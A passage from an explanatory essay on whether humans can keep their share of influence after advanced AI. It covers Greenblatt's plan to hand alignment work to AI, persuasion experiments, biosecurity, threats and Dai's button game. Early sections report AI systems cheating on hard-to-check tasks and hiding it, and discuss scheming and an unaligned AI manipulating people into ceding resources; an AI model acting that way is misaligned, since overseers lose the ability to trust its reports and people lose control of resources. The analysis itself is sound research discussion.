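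Greenblatt aims for systems that are about as trustworthy as a diverse group of fairly virtuous safety researchers, and about as capable as the best human experts. Waiting for much more capable systems would be worse, since those are more likely to scheme and harder to oversee. One objection is that safety researchers disagree about nearly everything, so such judgements must be very hard to get right. Greenblatt replies that several well-known researchers with very different views would probably all do well enough. Worse judgement within that range might make the work five times slower, but it wouldn't greatly increase the danger as long as the AI systems had a moderate amount of time.

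Testing for these qualities is difficult because checking a project that takes years of thought can take people years as well. Greenblatt suggests testing the systems on subjects that people already understand well, or having the systems reproduce unpublished research. Researchers could also train systems with deliberately weak supervision and measure how badly the systems behave on harder tasks, to estimate what happens when people can't supervise them at all.

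There was little sign in early 2026 that AI met these conditions. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Greenblatt wrote that AI systems seemed to be improving faster at making their work look good than at doing good work, especially where the work was hard to check. They often failed to mention when they had cheated, even to users who would obviously want to know. The low cheating rates that Gray Swan measured for the best models in December are more encouraging, but they come from tasks where an evaluator could tell that a model had cheated.

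*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes how this weakness could ruin the plan even if the AIs aren't scheming. Before people trust a new AI, they need to estimate how likely it is to be dangerous. Several of the tasks involved are hard to check, so AIs doing this work could make honest mistakes that lead people to believe a badly misaligned system is safe. In Greenblatt's proposal, each generation of AI makes this judgement about the next one.

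### Too little time and the wrong incentives

Greenblatt wrote the proposal mainly for developers in a hurry, and says that rushing the handover carries huge risks. Buying more time would be much better. With only a few months to prepare, the testing would probably be "a huge mess", while a few years would make it much easier. If developers use more of their lead to prepare the AI, a good start becomes more likely, but the AI has less time to deal with the dangers afterwards. If time runs out, they might have to hand over even though they expect it to go badly, because the next developer would do worse.

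Some of the obstacles are political. Handing control to AI sounds more frightening than training a more powerful model, so a company might deny that it was doing so and avoid the preparation that would make the handover safer. An AI with good judgement might also conclude that the company was behaving recklessly and tell its staff, which would give the company a reason to train the AI to be less honest.

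The company might also ignore the AI's advice to slow down. Greenblatt imagines leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance that it takes over, than a 20% chance of building it with no risk. An AI that stayed corrigible to those leaders would have to go along with their choice. Greenblatt leaves open which people the AI should answer to, but mentions part of the US government as one possibility. So the people who keep the decisions about values could be a very small group.

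## Persuasion, manipulation and changing values

A rival can redirect an aligned AI by changing what its users want, without tampering with the AI itself. Suppose Alice's AI has earned her a fortune and is holding it until she decides how to use it. If someone convinces her that the world needs as many paperclips as possible, her AI will follow her instructions and spend the fortune on paperclips.

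Christiano included this problem in his 2019 list of failures and called it "persuasion as fragility". People cannot use the same attack against a paperclip maximizer, because its goal doesn't depend on anyone whose mind they could change. Christiano thought this could be a huge liability if people are very easy to manipulate and insist on talking to one another anyway. He suspected it might be worse than physical threats, because people might not mind hiding from a plague but would lose much more by cutting themselves off from other people.

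The losses could build up slowly. Suppose an unaligned AI starts with 1% of the world's resources, and every year it talks people into giving it 1% of whatever they still hold. After fifty years, people's share has fallen from 99% to about 60%, even if their own AI systems match the rival at everything else. This example assumes the gifts are permanent. If the people it persuaded kept their resources, their friends could still argue them out of their new views.

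### Values that are easier to argue for

Persuasion can shift the future even when every AI is aligned. Christiano imagines that a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, wins converts more easily than a subtle mixture of values. Its supporters could then gain allies by spending money on persuasion. People with subtler values could copy the campaign with the same budget, but they would win fewer converts.

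Christiano credits Wei Dai with emphasizing this problem. He thinks it ultimately matters more than the danger of a rival redirecting people's AI, because it arises even before anyone has powerful AI.

A large majority gives little protection here. Suppose 99% of people hold subtle values and 1% hold the simple ideology. Each year 2% of the first group convert to the ideology, while 1% of the ideologues convert back. The first group shrinks to about 48% of the population in fifty years and eventually settles at a third. In general, if a fraction a of the first group converts each year and a fraction b of the ideologues converts back, the ideologues end up with a/(a + b) of the population, whatever share they started with.

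Some of this movement may be welcome, since people also change their minds when they hear a better argument. Christiano has mixed feelings for this reason. His own views come partly from persuasion he wouldn't endorse, which makes him more sympathetic to future people whose views have a similar history. But if someone searched every possible argument for one that made a person want to maximize complexity, he wouldn't conclude that the person was probably right.

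### Drift between generations

Values also change because people die and their children think differently. Christiano gives the example of a sixteenth-century noble with very specific wishes for the twenty-first century, who would have had hardly any way to act on them. A noble who wanted later and wiser generations to get what they wanted would have had the much easier task of making sure that civilization did nothing rash in the meantime.

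Strategy-stealing fails here because parents cannot pass on their values intact, whereas a machine might. Christiano considers this the most obvious and important way strategy-stealing has failed in the past, but he first guessed that it worried him about ten times less than other kinds of value drift.

His main reason is a sense of fairness between generations. People today have their values because many earlier generations gave way to the next, so he is inclined to do the same for those who follow. He might easily have been born into a later generation. If he thinks he understands morality better than his ancestors did, he should expect his descendants to understand it better still. He also thought there was a good chance that machines would make most decisions within sixty years, after which people could choose whether to hand over to a new generation.

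These reasons apply to the kind of change that produced today's values. Christiano is less comfortable with unprecedented changes, such as genetic engineering that alters what people want, or some combination of technology and culture that makes later generations just as alien. He puts this low on his list of worries, partly because he expects AI to arrive first.

AI persuasion is hard to place on this scale. Children have always absorbed opinions from parents, teachers and preachers, and a chatbot could be one more teacher. But fairness to the next generation is a much stronger reason to accept the conclusions its members reach than to accept whatever a company or a rival AI has trained them to believe.

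### Keeping persuaders out

The simplest defence against persuasion is isolation. Christiano points out that people could stop talking to others except in tightly controlled settings, but he doubts that they would accept being so cut off.

Isolation would also damage the deliberation it is meant to protect, because people find their mistakes largely by arguing with those who disagree. If persuasion became powerful enough, Alice could not tell whether Bob, or an AI speaking for him, was discussing a question in good faith or trying to manipulate her. Small groups whose members trusted each other could keep thinking together, but they would have no way to pass on what they learned to outsiders, who would have good reason to suspect manipulation. Christiano's plan to separate deliberation from competition has the same problem, because an argument between rivals can be both deliberation and competition.

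Alice could instead have her AI read everything first and remove the manipulation. But the AI would need to distinguish manipulative arguments from good ones, and Alice may be unable to explain the difference.

### Distrusting the odd one out

In an appendix to their work on getting honest answers from AI, Christiano and colleagues propose a way around this. An AI that answers factual questions honestly could tell Alice that tomorrow she will be alive and fed and will have talked to a stranger. It might not be able to tell her that the stranger will start her toward a conclusion she would now reject, because a clever plan that works for reasons she can't follow looks the same to her as chance.

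So they don't ask the AI to recognize manipulation. They rely on its being rare, because it happens only when somebody chooses their actions very carefully. Their example is a ten-second advertisement:

1. A brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips picks an advertisement, and Alice watches it. Five years later she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes herself to making them. Nothing she did in those five years looks suspicious, even to someone who examines them closely.
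2. Before she watched it, Alice could have seen any of a great many other advertisements. She didn't understand how any of them would affect her values, so she had no strong preference among them.
3. The AI predicts what she would have concluded after each one. In almost every case, she thinks a world devoted to paperclips would be pretty bad.
4. The AI judges the paperclip plan by the average of these conclusions, so the one version of Alice who loves paperclips has very little influence.

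Suppose there are a thousand possible advertisements, and a different version of Alice sees each one. The Alice who sees the marketer's choice gives the paperclip future 100 points and the other 999 give it none, so it averages 0.1. If those 999 give another future 60 points, it averages about 60 even if the first Alice gives it none. The AI picks the second future without knowing how the advertisement worked, or even that anyone meant it to persuade her.

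The method should do well against a rival who targets Alice, but it offers no protection against values that are easier to argue for. If a simple ideology would win her over in 900 of the thousand cases, averaging would favor the ideology over the views of the hundred versions of Alice who resisted it. The method would also discount rare insights. If Alice came across a book that changed her mind for excellent reasons in only one case, it would affect the average as little as the advertisement does.

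### Other choices and unusual conditions

Christiano and colleagues call the proposal their current best guess and name two difficulties. One is that the AI has to work out what would have happened if things had gone differently, which is fairly easy for its own possible actions but much harder for someone else's choices. The marketer picked that advertisement because it would work on Alice. If the marketer had picked another, it might have been because they had a different goal, knew less about Alice or made a mistake, and the answer may depend on which of these the AI assumes.

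The AI might also know that a manipulator exists but be unable to work out which advertisements the manipulator considered. The authors hope that whatever rough reasoning lets the AI predict the effects of a rival's plan will also let it predict the alternatives. They call this plausible but far from certain, and think it may remain an open problem even after researchers have taught AI to answer factual questions honestly.

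The other difficulty is that sound thinking may depend on rare conditions. Their example is again the air people breathe. If the AI compared many possible atmospheres, it would find that people slowly lose their sanity in most of them. The sane conclusion would then be unusual, so the averaging would discard it.

They therefore treat the average only as a starting presumption, which they drop if a particular situation can be shown to be the one most like the conditions people are adapted to. They don't give the default outcome the same privilege, because a manipulator may have arranged it. With this change, the AI no longer has to recognize manipulation, but it needs a view about which conditions help people think well. Such a view is fairly simple to form about air but harder to form about conversation, since people have always lived among others who were trying to persuade them.

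### How persuasive conversational AI is

Experiments can't test persuasion by machines far more capable than today's, but they give a starting point. The largest is reported in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), later published in *Science*. In it, 76,977 adults in the UK each talked to one of 19 language models, and the conversations covered 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A conversation moved them an average of 9.4 points towards the model's side, compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 points if they had disagreed at the start. A month after talking to GPT-4o, participants still showed between 36% and 42% of the original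 change.

The models persuaded people mostly by giving them many factual claims. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. About 30% of the claims made by the most persuasive combinations were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. However, telling a model to invent evidence did not make it significantly more persuasive, so the errors may be a by-product of making so many claims.

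Persuasive skill was also easy to copy. The researchers built a system to predict which of a model's possible replies would be most convincing. When a small, freely available model used it, the model's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, matching that of a much larger version of GPT-4o. This supports the strategy-stealing assumption, at least where two groups of people compete for the same audience, because neither is likely to keep the technique to itself for long.

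AI now does better than expert human persuaders in written conversation. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 6,923 people in which AI moved opinions by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, four of whom were world champions. The participants could hardly tell true claims from false ones. Their sense of whether a partner had made things up had almost no relation to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

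The AI lost its advantage when the researchers limited it to replies of about fifty words, sent at human typing speed. It then did no better than debaters who had practised against it. This suggests one practical way to apply the rule about keeping people in familiar conditions, which is to make AI systems argue at a human pace, though they would still be as persuasive as a very good debater.

Most of the effect wore off. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. This is reassuring about opinions but less so about decisions. In another experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 14.7 pence more on average than those who had talked to professional fundraisers. Four and a half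 months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation decision, but participants had already made the first donations. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also reports sizeable effects on political behaviour.

Someone who wants Alice's fortune therefore needs her to agree only until her AI has carried out the instruction. A compulsory wait of several months before any irreversible transfer would be an easy defence against persuasion that fades this quickly, but it would do less against a persuader who came back every week.

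### Persuasion in everyday use

People in these experiments agreed to discuss a particular subject, which makes persuasion easier than in ordinary life. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a chatbot that had to wait for a chance to raise the subject. They built their own chatbot service and recruited 3,160 people who used it for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, some of them had a version that slipped in arguments against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally.

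Eight weeks of the hidden campaign moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the participants had been voting on a basic income of $1,500 a month, the hidden campaign would have changed the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by 21.

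This is partly because the subject rarely came up. Four in ten people in the hidden campaign never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. But those who did see it still changed their views much less than people who had the open conversation, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a sustained argument. People in the hidden campaign also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

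Velez and colleagues point out that hidden persuasion has to appear in what a chatbot writes, so outsiders could find it by comparing its answers to the same questions over time. This would work against a company that changed its chatbot's instructions, but it would be much harder to use against a rival that chose a single advertisement for a single person.

The experiment probably understates what a determined rival could do. The researchers deliberately kept the chatbot restrained, and they changed only its instructions rather than training it to persuade. A rival might also have years, and could reach people through news, friends and entertainment as well as one chatbot.

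### False beliefs and common ground

AI can also help people think better. Velez and colleagues cite nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. If AI were naturally better at spreading truth than falsehood, powerful persuasion might improve deliberation.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans, who each discussed with an AI a conspiracy theory they felt unsure about. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points out of 100 when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued in favour. The difference in size between these two effects was not statistically significant. The ordinary version of GPT-4o produced similar results.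 Participants also rated the AI that promoted conspiracies as more informative than the one that argued against them.

Some results suggested that truth had an advantage. When the AI argued against a theory, 16% of people changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when it argued in favour. A second conversation that corrected the false claims left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. When the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments, it raised belief in conspiracy theories by 4.6 points, about two thirds less than before, while its effect when arguing against them hardly changed.

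A rule that AI must be accurate therefore looks like a useful defence, although a careful selection of true facts can still mislead people a little. The rule also works better for facts than for values, because a fact-checker can reject a false claim about a vaccine but not the claim that complexity matters most. It would help against an ideology only where the ideology depends on false claims about the world.

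AI persuasion might also affect political sides unequally. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary partly on experiments with voters in the United States, Canada and Poland, Vargiu and Nai (2025) warn that the facts chatbots give are less reliable when the chatbots support right-wing positions. According to Nature Asia (2025), they concluded that AI persuasion can exploit imbalances in what models know and can spread uneven inaccuracies even when the models are instructed to be truthful.

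AI can also help opponents understand each other without changing either side's mind. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) compared several kinds of AI conversation meant to reduce hostility between political groups. Conversations in which people argued for their own views softened attitudes immediately. Arguing for the other side seemed to make people better at seeing its perspective. This effect appeared later but may have lasted longer. The evidence that it lasted is exploratory, and the researchers discarded 27% of the first session's submissions for poor quality. If the result holds up, it would suit Christiano's plan well, since people could learn from their opponents while working out the arguments themselves.

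### Whether some values have an advantage

These experiments support the worry that a rival could redirect people's AI by changing those people's minds, although the effects in everyday use are small so far. They provide much less evidence about whether some values are easier to argue for than others. To test that, researchers would need to have equally capable AI systems argue for competing values with similar audiences, then count how many people each side gained and kept.

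In studies that tested both directions, AI has usually been able to shift people's views either way. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that before the 2024 American election, chatbots supporting Donald Trump moved Kamala Harris's voters towards him, and chatbots supporting Harris moved Trump's voters towards her. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) puts the shift among likely Trump voters at 3.9 points after about six minutes of conversation.

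In the basic income experiment, arguments against the policy worked better in open conversation, while arguments in favour worked better in the hidden campaign. In open conversation, the AI moved supporters by 0.42 standard deviations when it argued against the policy, and opponents by 0.22 when it argued in favour. In the hidden campaign, the effect was 0.057 for arguments in favour and 0.022 for arguments against. The arguments in favour were easier to fit naturally into other conversations, so people came across them more often. The researchers made these comparisons after seeing the data, so they are only suggestive, but they do show that an idea's advantage can depend on how people encounter it as well as on what it says.

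All these results concern facts, policies and candidates. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, came closer to values by asking 53 people to rate the immorality of situations, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then argued for a stricter judgement if someone's rating was below the midpoint and a more lenient one if it was above. On average, ratings rose from 3.2 to 4.4 when the chatbot argued for strictness and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 when it argued for leniency. Both changes were still present two weeks later.

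These results don't show that AI can make people stricter more easily than it can make them lenient. The two groups of ratings concerned different situations, and only 26 people gave any rating low enough for the chatbot to argue for strictness. The chatbot also always pushed towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The researchers report that further checks ruled out this drift as an explanation, but the design still doesn't allow a comparison of the appeal of the two moral positions.

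There is no good evidence yet that AI persuasion favours some ultimate values, and little evidence against it. Small average effects don't settle the question, because when two groups keep converting each other's members, their final shares depend on the ratio between the two conversion rates. Halving both rates would delay the result without changing it. An advantage too small to notice in an eight-week experiment could therefore matter a great deal to people who plan to deliberate for a generation.

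## Threats, recklessness and the need to keep people alive

People need food, clean air and protection from disease, and an AI does not. An AI that is indifferent to human life can threaten to release a plague or ruin the harvest, and people's own AI systems can't threaten it in the same way. Christiano lists this physical fragility as another way the strategy-stealing assumption could fail.

The need to stay alive is a particular problem for people who plan to decide later, because they have to survive long enough to finish deciding. Someone with settled values could write them down and leave an AI to act on them after everyone had died.

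Christiano replies that machines also depend on fragile infrastructure, such as power stations and chip factories, which their opponents could attack. He adds that, in an extreme case, an aligned AI could store people somewhere safe and revive them once the danger had passed.

Neither reply removes the imbalance. People rely on power stations too, so a blackout that stopped an unaligned AI might also stop their water pumps and their own AI. Nobody can yet store and revive a person, and someone in storage couldn't check what the AI was doing or correct it. Greenblatt mentions the less drastic defence of living in a sealed bunker, and accepts that matching a rival could in principle require something that unpleasant.

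People's fragility barely matters if protecting them takes few resources, because a large majority can easily spend those resources once. Fragility is a serious problem if an attack can't be stopped by any defence within the majority's means.

### Defending against engineered disease

*Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (Turner, 2025) summarizes a report from the research organization RAND, in which Casey Aveggio and colleagues identify four advantages that attackers have over defenders in biology. A disease spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and deliver every dose of a vaccine. Making a pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but protecting the world from it costs billions. An attacker needs only one disease, while defenders must prepare for more than 1,500 known ones and any that someone might engineer. An attacker can also fail many times, but a single failure by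 the defenders could be catastrophic.

Defenders have more money and equipment, and they can work in the open. These advantages would help less against the rival in Christiano's argument, because an AI with 1% of the world's resources would be richer than most governments.

AI is also making biological design easier. Researchers have used it to write complete genetic instructions for viruses that infect bacteria, and some of the designs worked in the laboratory, according to Gavi's *AI‑designed viruses are a test of whether biosecurity can keep pace*. Kaelber (2026), in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, gives rough success rates for a related task, designing proteins that attach to a chosen target. About one design in a thousand worked in 2022, and about half did in 2025. Small teams can therefore do work that they couldn't do before.

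Kaelber, who works on AI-assisted bioengineering, still thinks that AI can only modify existing viruses, not invent new ones from scratch, and that attackers will need supplies they can't easily get. The best defence would then be to get better at fighting pandemics of known viruses. Snyder-Beattie (2025), in *The four pillars*, considers this a good approach to natural diseases but hopeless against a determined enemy, who can choose something defenders haven't prepared for. Part of the disagreement arises because Kaelber's claim concerns the near term. An AI able to compete for the whole future would be much more like the enemy Snyder-Beattie describes.

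Snyder-Beattie, who has led biosecurity funding at Open Philanthropy, proposes defences that don't depend on knowing the disease. Every pathogen has to enter the body, and the lungs are the easiest way in. A reusable rubber respirator can filter out 99% of the particles in the air its wearer breathes in. If an infected person and a healthy person both wear one that also filters exhaled air, only about one particle in 10,000 gets through, which might be enough to stop any disease that spreads between people. For less than $500 million, the United States could stockpile 30 million respirators, probably enough to protect the workers who keep its power, water and hospitals running.

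People also have to notice the disease in time. Snyder-Beattie wants routine genetic sequencing to detect any new pathogen at least a month before most of the world has caught it. If cases double every three days, they double ten times in a month, growing about a thousandfold. Sequencing would therefore have to detect the pathogen by the time about 0.1% of people had caught it.

Together with ways to make buildings safe, these measures might be in place by the end of 2027 for less than $1 billion, roughly 1/30,000 of annual US GDP. If the measures work, keeping people alive would use up almost none of the resources they need to compete for influence. Shulman had argued earlier, in *Envisioning a world immune*, that such technology could let people contain any new pandemic immediately, at falling cost.

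The plan is weakest against mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms whose molecules are mirror images of those in ordinary life. In the worst case they would infect people, animals and plants and survive in soil and dust. Masks work best when infected people wear them too, so they would protect people less against bacteria from contaminated ground, and they would do nothing for crops. People would also need clean buildings to eat and sleep in. Finland and Switzerland have shelters that could protect their citizens while food lasted, but those citizens make up only about 0.2% of the world's population. Cheaper ideas, such as turning household insulation into air filters, still need testing.

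Scharfman and Strahle (2026), in *Biosecurity Strategy*, argue that AI helps attackers more than defenders, because software improves much faster than anyone can build physical defences. This argument applies more to vaccines, which people usually develop after a disease appears, than to respirators, which can be stored for more than ten years. But AI may also help people develop vaccines. Euronews' *Scientists design first ‘universal vaccine’ with the help of AI* (2026) describes one that might protect people against viruses nobody has encountered.

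Defence therefore looks affordable against most diseases, but people have to pay for it before they need it. According to *Reasons to be pessimistic and optimistic*, the American government's 2026 budget proposal would have cut $361 million from BARDA, an agency that funds emergency vaccines and drugs. That is nearly three quarters of the cost of Snyder-Beattie's respirators. In *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, the biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange estimated a 1–2% chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 and expected the risk to rise. Even at a constant 1.5% a year, the chance of at least one such pandemic within twenty years would be about 26%.

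Good defences also make threats less useful, because an AI gains little by threatening people with a plague they can survive. The Belfer Center's *Deterrence by Resilience* is named after this idea.

### A threat the majority cannot copy

An AI could release a plague with little harm to itself, because a plague doesn't affect machines. Other threats would destroy whoever carried them out. In Christiano's example, agents with 1% of the world's resources threaten to destroy everything unless they get half.

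Suppose both sides care only about their own share. The 1% start with one point and threaten to destroy everything unless they get 50. They would have 50 points if the others gave in and none if they carried out the threat, so making it is worthwhile if it has more than a 2% chance of working. If the 99% made the same threat to get the last point, they would be risking 99 points to gain one, so they would need to be more than 99% sure of success.

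Dividing the 99% into groups the size of the threatening side doesn't help. Each group would have the same incentive to threaten, but a hundred parties can't all have half. If several tried it, everyone would be ruined as soon as anybody refused a group that would carry out its threat. People who care about what they would be destroying would also have trouble making their threats believable.

Once someone has made the threat, giving in leaves the majority with 50 points. Refusing leaves them with 99 if the threat is a bluff and none if it is real, so refusing is better only if the chance that the threat is real is below about 49.5%.

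### Gambling with everyone's future

A reckless agent can gain an advantage without threatening anyone. Suppose a technology doubles its user's share at other people's expense but has a 1% chance of destroying the world. An agent that has 1% of resources and cares only about its share expects to end up with 1.98%, so it takes the gamble. People who refuse to use the technology lose part of their share. But if a hundred agents with 1% each all use it, nobody's share changes, and if the risks are independent, the world has only about a 37% chance of surviving.

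A small group gets the whole gain from its own gamble but bears only a small part of the loss, so it has less reason to be careful than a large group. An agent's values also affect how much it will risk. One that considers defeat as bad as the end of the world will accept almost any risk to avoid defeat, and one that actively wants others to have less may not mind reducing the total available to everyone.

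Christiano doesn't think recklessness is a big problem, because it seems much easier to cause human extinction on purpose than by accident. Wei Dai replied that some people might cause it on purpose, for example to end all suffering, and could build AI systems with that goal. Christiano agreed that people who want an empty universe have an advantage, and thought this might deserve a separate place on the list. Such people don't need to gather lasting influence or keep anyone alive, and nobody with other goals can copy a strategy that ends in destroying everything.

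Christiano's reply also makes the problem of threats look worse. If killing everyone on purpose is comparatively easy, more agents can credibly threaten to do it.

### Wei Dai's button game

In 2026 Dai invented a small game to show how willingness to risk ruin can decide a contest even if nobody takes the risk. At most one of the two players, A and B, can win. A would prefer to win but also thinks a win for B is fairly good, while B cares only about winning.

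| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B |
|---|---|---|
| A wins | 3 | 0 |
| B wins | 2 | 3 |
| Both lose | 0 | 0 |

The game has up to three stages:

1. A can press a button, pass or surrender. Pressing ends the game, with a 60% chance that A wins and a 40% chance that both lose. Surrendering gives B the win.
2. If A passes, B has the same options. Pressing now gives B a 60% chance of winning and again a 40% chance that both lose.
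3. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

We can solve the game by backward induction, which means starting at the end and working backwards. If B gets a turn, pressing is worth 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 to B, passing is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and surrendering is worth nothing, so B will press. A can therefore foresee that passing leads to a 60% chance that B wins and a 40% chance of ruin.

The next table shows what each of A's moves is worth, first in Dai's game and then in a version where A doesn't value a win for B at all.

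| A's move | What follows | Worth to A if a B win is worth 2 | Worth to A if a B win is worth 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press | 60% A wins, 40% both lose | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Pass | 60% B wins, 40% both lose | 1.2 | 0 |
| Surrender | B wins | 2 | 0 |

In Dai's game, A surrenders, and B wins without pressing the button. If A didn't care about B's success, A would press it, with a 60% chance of winning and a 40% risk of ruin. Because A does care, A gives up any chance of winning, but the world is safer, and surrender is still the best move by A's own standards.

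A gives way only if it values a win for B more than 60% as much as its own. This threshold equals the chance that the button works, so if the button worked 90% of the time, A would surrender only if it valued B's win more than 90% as much as its own. If the button worked less than half the time, B would rather pass than press, so A could safely pass too.

The game fits a race between two countries or companies better than a contest with a paperclip maximizer, because few people would value a universe full of paperclips at two thirds of their own success. It could also describe a contest with an AI whose goals people partly share. If a rival's victory seemed worthless to people, they would be as ready to press the button as the rival was, and their problem would be the 40% chance of ruin.

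The game doesn't satisfy the unit-sum premise of Taylor's theorem. The players' payoffs add up to 3 if A wins, 5 if B wins and 0 if both lose, and no change of scale can make these totals equal. A's generosity affects its choice only because both players can lose. If a failed press gave the other player the win instead of destroying both, pressing would be worth 2.6 to A, passing 2.4 and surrendering 2, so A would press, as a selfish player would. With only two possible outcomes, A does best by making its preferred one more likely, however much it likes the other.

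### How close the real contest is to unit-sum

Dai offered the game as a reason to doubt that strategy-stealing works even for agents who care only about outcomes. Greenblatt replied that, if alignment is solved, the contest is still mostly unit-sum for those who care about long-run resources.

One of the exceptions Greenblatt allowed for is vacuum decay. Physicists have speculated that empty space could shift into a more stable state, and that the change would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. If someone could start this deliberately, even an agent with very few resources could threaten everyone.

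Dai thought the exceptions were larger. A great war could destroy much of what people hoped to inherit, and a race for distant galaxies could use up resources that all sides wanted. Dai also suggested that resources might be worth more in one place than divided. If value grew with the square of mass, for example, two separate halves would together be worth half as much as the whole.

Greenblatt expected negotiation to prevent most of the waste, because few parties would have values that made agreement difficult. But negotiation is easy in Dai's game too. Nobody takes a risk, nothing is wasted, and neither player could do better without the other doing worse, yet A still loses. Dai concluded that parties that can credibly threaten to ruin the world, or to risk ruining it, have a large advantage that others can't copy, even when everyone reaches an agreement.

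So the amount a small party could destroy is a better measure of how far the contest is from unit-sum than the amount of waste people expect. In Christiano's example, the 1% could end up with half of everything without destroying any of it. If they were able to destroy only 2% of the world's resources, the majority would have no reason to give up more than that to stop them. Greenblatt's view is therefore plausible for a future where people have spread across many stars and no ordinary weapon can reach them all. It is much less convincing on Earth, where one pathogen might reach everybody, or if vacuum decay turns out to be possible.

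Threats and recklessness are only one of Finnveden's three groups of failures, and people would still need food and clean air even if bargaining were solved perfectly. But the failures can make one another worse. People who are easier to kill have more to fear from a rival's threats, so money spent on respirators and shelters also strengthens their bargaining position.

### Refusing to give in

People might keep their share of the future despite threats by committing themselves, or their AI systems, never to yield to one. If a minority with a 1% share knows this in advance, it has nothing to gain by threatening to destroy everything and could lose the share it has. The minority then keeps its 1%, the majority keeps its 99%, and nobody has to copy the strategy of making threats.

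But the majority has to commit to refusing the threat first, and make that commitment believable. If the 1% have already bound themselves to carry out the threat, refusing leads to ruin. Both sides therefore have a reason to commit as early as they can, perhaps before they understand what they are committing to. People hoped to avoid this kind of haste by leaving their decisions until later. An AI might be able to make a believable commitment more easily than a government could, if others could inspect how the AI makes decisions, but that would help the side making the threat as much as the side refusing it.

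Philosophers disagree about whether a rational agent would follow through on a commitment to refuse a threat, or on the threat itself. By the time the majority has to refuse, giving in might save half of the future and refusing might save none of it. The threatening side has the same difficulty, because it gains nothing by destroying everything once the others have refused. The philosopher David Gauthier argued in 1984 that an agent could rationally carry out a threat to retaliate if it had been rational to form that intention. In 1994 he kept this view for promises to cooperate but dropped it for threats. If his later view is right, people have less reason to believe a threat of total destruction from a rational opponent. But an AI's designers could have built it to carry out its threats even when that is irrational, and refusal wouldn't deter an agent that wants an empty universe.

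Refusal also doesn't deal with recklessness. Someone who makes a threat would rather not carry it out, so others can discourage threats by making sure they bring no reward. In Dai's game, B presses the button because pressing is worth more to B than passing, not to influence A. If A promised never to surrender, A would have to press instead, which is worth 1.8 rather than 2 and brings back the 40% risk of ruin.

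The promise is useful only if the players can also make a binding agreement before the game begins. If B knows that A will press the button unless they reach an agreement, B expects to get nothing without one. Both players would then gain by agreeing to give up the button and toss a coin, which is worth 2.5 to A and 1.5 to B. But the agreement has to stop B from pressing the button when its turn comes, because pressing would be worth 1.8 to B.

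## Saving, moral limits and the race for resources in space

People want many things besides influence over the distant future, such as good food, holidays and schools for their children, and few would give all of these up for more influence over other galaxies. An AI that cares only about the long run would not spend resources on these things. This is the last failure on Christiano's list, under the title "Other preferences".

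In the usual example, people control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%. If the AI invests all of its resources in future influence and people invest only a tenth of theirs, people invest 9.9% of the world's resources and the AI invests 1%. The AI ends up with about 9% of the influence instead of 1%.

Christiano thinks people would lose this much only once. He suggests counting only the part of people's preferences that concerns the long term. On this view, someone who mostly wants a comfortable life gets little influence over the distant future because they chose to put few resources toward it. People can still use the resources they do invest to copy whatever the AI does.

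Wei Dai found this too glib. If people thought harder, they might wish they had given the long run much more weight, and by then they could have lost much of what the universe had to offer. Dai also wasn't sure that the loss would happen only once.

### A loss that repeats every year

Suppose investments earn 30% a year, an example rate from a 2026 interview with the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell on the Dwarkesh Podcast. People reinvest 90% of their returns and spend the rest, so their wealth grows by 27% a year. The AI reinvests everything and grows by 30%. After n years, people have

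99 × (1.27/1.30)ⁿ

times as much as the AI. This ratio falls to one after about 197 years. Spending a tenth of one's investment income is hardly extravagant, but it would use up a 99-to-1 lead in two centuries. If investments earned only 5%, the same habit would take about 960 years to do it.

This looks much worse than Christiano's one-time loss because nobody on the human side keeps up. In his example, people set aside a tenth of their resources and never spend it, so that tenth grows as fast as the AI's holdings. In the real world, some people would probably save as much as the AI and others would save less. If people who reinvested everything owned a tenth of human wealth, they would keep pace with the AI while everyone else fell behind, and the AI's share would level off at about 9%. If they owned only a hundredth, the AI would end up with about half. In the long run, people's share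 depends far more on how much of their wealth belongs to people as patient as the AI than on how much the average person saves.

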